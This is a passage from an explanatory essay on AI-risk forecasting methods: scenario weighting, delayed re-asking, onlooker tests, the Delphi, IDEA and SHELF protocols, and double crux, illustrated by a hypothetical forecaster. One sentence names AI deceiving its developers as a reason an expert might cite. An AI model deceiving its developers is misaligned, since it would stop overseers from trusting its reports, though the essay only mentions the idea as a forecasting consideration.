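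The organisers can also compare her original estimate of 8% with the figure for the scenario closest to what she expects. Suppose that scenario has fast progress, good evidence on control, no strict rules and worried peers. Her log-odds are then −4.60 + 1.10 + 0.18 + 0.92 = −2.40, or about 8.3%, which is close to her original estimate. With calm peers, the figure drops to 3.5%. If the figure for the closest scenario were 2%, the organisers would know that something missing from the scenarios was raising her original estimate.

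Real answers would vary somewhat at random. Suppose Ruth's vary by a factor of about 1.5 in the odds, a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds. With 16 balanced scenarios, each weight would have a standard error of 0.2. The organisers could be confident that her peers mattered (a weight of 0.92) but couldn't tell whether government rules mattered a little or not at all (a weight of 0.18). Repeating a few scenarios later in the session would show how much her answers vary.

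Ruth might also notice that the organisers are testing whether she follows the crowd, and resist. To hide the test, they could drop peer opinion from the scenarios and instead randomly vary the estimates quoted in the panel's background reading. But that would show only how much peers influence the panel on average.

The most serious weakness is that Ruth's reactions to scenarios may have little to do with how she arrived at 8%. She formed that estimate over lunch and years of reading, not by comparing written scenarios. The scenarios supply the considerations, and she may decide how to weigh them on the spot. The fitted weights would then accurately describe a way of judging that she didn't have before the experiment, much like the jam ratings.

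The starting point, *b*₀, also stays unexplained, and most of the disagreement may lie there. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the sceptics' median ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 200. Ruth's four considerations together multiply her odds by only 18. If other experts react about as strongly as she does, sceptics and concerned experts could agree completely about the state of the world in 2030 and still give very different risk estimates.

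### Other ways to catch a wrong reason

Several simpler tools catch particular failures, and organisers could combine them.

| Tool | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised wording | Influences experts can't notice because they see one version | Which individuals it affected |
| Thinking aloud while forecasting | Forgotten steps, and reasons the expert makes up afterwards | Anything she never puts into words |
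| Recording reasons before discussion | Reasons borrowed from the group | Reasons borrowed earlier |
| Asking again after a delay | Reasons that change while the number stays put | Answers she simply remembers |
| Onlookers predicting her answers | Rationales that say little about how she judges | What originally produced her estimate |

Thinking aloud works better for forecasts that experts work out during the session than for estimates they simply recall. Organisers should also have some experts work in silence to see whether the forecasts differ, because thinking aloud helped Russo's students with some problems and hurt them with others.

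Recording experts' reasons before a discussion matters because people misremember what they used to think. Suppose Ruth gives her risk estimate on Monday and explains it by writing about regulation. If she hears a colleague talk about AI deceiving its developers on Tuesday and cites deception on Wednesday, the organisers can see that she added that reason after making her estimate.

Asking again after a delay works in a similar way. Suppose that six months later Ruth can't see her old answers, gives 8% again and writes only about deception, not slow regulation. That suggests her estimate didn't depend on the regulation argument. A single switch is weak evidence, though, since she may believe both arguments and have picked a different one to fill a small box. And if her number changes while her reasons stay the same, she may only be guessing a little differently. Cash and Oppenheimer's home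 buyers were inconsistent even a day or two apart.

The onlooker test measures whether a rationale helps people predict what its author would say in other circumstances. One group of onlookers sees only Ruth's 8%, and another sees the 8% and her rationale. Both groups then predict her answers to the scenarios. Onlookers who have read in her rationale that slow regulation is the problem will expect strict rules to reassure her, and might guess that her estimate would fall to 4%. It would actually fall only to 7%, so the onlookers who saw only her number might well predict her answer more accurately.

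This test is stricter than asking whether a rationale is convincing, and it doesn't depend on Ruth's memory. It also has an advantage over checking the rationale against her stated weights, because the two could agree and both be wrong. But a good result would show only that the rationale describes how she judges scenarios now.

### What the standard protocols record

Organisers rarely need to invent a procedure, because other fields have elicited expert judgments for decades. Three of the best-known protocols, Delphi, IDEA and SHELF, can all produce a written record of experts' reasons, but that record is used mainly to justify their judgments.

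RAND researchers developed Delphi, with its repeated rounds of anonymous answers, in the 1950s. In some early studies, the organisers asked for reasons only from people whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group. This is an efficient way to find out whether the outliers know something the others don't, but people can avoid having to defend their answers by moving them towards the middle. It also leaves no record of the reasons of people in the middle half, who may all have relied on the same source.

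IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question and makes a private first estimate, with notes on her reasoning and sources. The group then sees everyone's estimates and discusses them, and each expert makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, which should make them think about evidence in both directions. That would settle what counts as a contrary reason for an estimate of 8%, since reasons for a higher figure and reasons for a lower one would both count.

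Of the three, IDEA's first-round notes come closest to a record of drivers, because experts write them before hearing from the rest of the group. But the notes are mainly meant to give the group something to discuss, by bringing out evidence that others lack and showing where people have read the question differently. Ruth would still write that regulation is slow. Comparing her two rounds would show whether the discussion changed her estimate, but not which part of it did.

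In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts review a common file of evidence, make private judgments and discuss their differences. A facilitator then helps them agree on a single probability distribution, which should represent what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Standard forms record the experts' backgrounds and interests, the evidence, the judgments and the reasoning behind the final distribution.

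SHELF produces an excellent audit trail, so it is well suited to a government that needs to defend a decision in public. But the final reasoning can't explain anyone's belief, because the distribution may not match what any member of the group believes. The private judgments from before the discussion are more useful than the agreed reasoning for finding out why Ruth in particular is worried.

All three protocols could accommodate a better test of reasons. A few scenarios would fit naturally into the private first round of IDEA or SHELF, and Delphi's later rounds already question experts again. The organisers would need to ask everyone for reasons, keep the first answers, and avoid showing experts their old rationales before they write new ones.

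### Double crux and the "true rejection"

People who argue about AI have informal versions of the counterfactual test. In the 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described people who dismissed his unusual views on the grounds that he had no PhD. He doubted that they would agree with him if he got one. He suggested that people ask themselves, before offering an objection, whether they would change their minds if it no longer applied. He also recognised that the real objection might be hard to put into words, for example if it rests on an intuition.

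The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, developed a two-person conversation method called double crux. Each person looks for a belief that, if false, would change their mind about the main question. They then look for a question they answer differently, where the answer could change either person's mind, and investigate it instead of trading arguments.

Suppose Ruth has this conversation with Owen, the sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. She first gives slow regulation as a reason for her estimate, and he asks whether she would come down to 1% if governments acted quickly. She says no, so they drop the subject. Eventually she realises that she would come down to 1% if AI spent ten years failing at long physical projects such as running a factory. Owen says he would go up to 8% if it succeeded. They have found a double crux, though neither had mentioned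 factories in a rationale.

The method is good at exposing justifications that don't affect the estimate, but like the counterfactual test, it can miss a real reason when another would have been enough without it. If Ruth had two arguments that were each enough to keep her at 8%, both would look like false reasons unless her partner asked what her estimate would be without either. An estimate that rests on a dozen weak considerations may have no crux. Ruth is also predicting her own reaction, and she could be wrong.

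No controlled trial seems to have tested whether double crux brings people's views closer together or makes their stated reasons more accurate. The 2023 debate was in effect a long, well-funded version of double crux, and even its best shared crux would hardly have narrowed the gap between a typical pair's estimates.

The idea has worked better where the two sides could settle their crux with an experiment. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe two camps of psychologists who disagreed about when people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in how confident they were in the main hypotheses. The project had no comparison group, so it can't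 show that the language models helped. The psychologists could also test their claims by experiment, while AI forecasters like Ruth and Owen may have to wait ten years to learn about the factory.

Organisers could borrow the useful part of both methods by asking under the rationale box, "If this reason turned out to be wrong, what would your estimate be?" The question would take a few seconds to answer, and experts could answer it for each reason separately and then for all of them together. Ruth would probably have entered 8% again.
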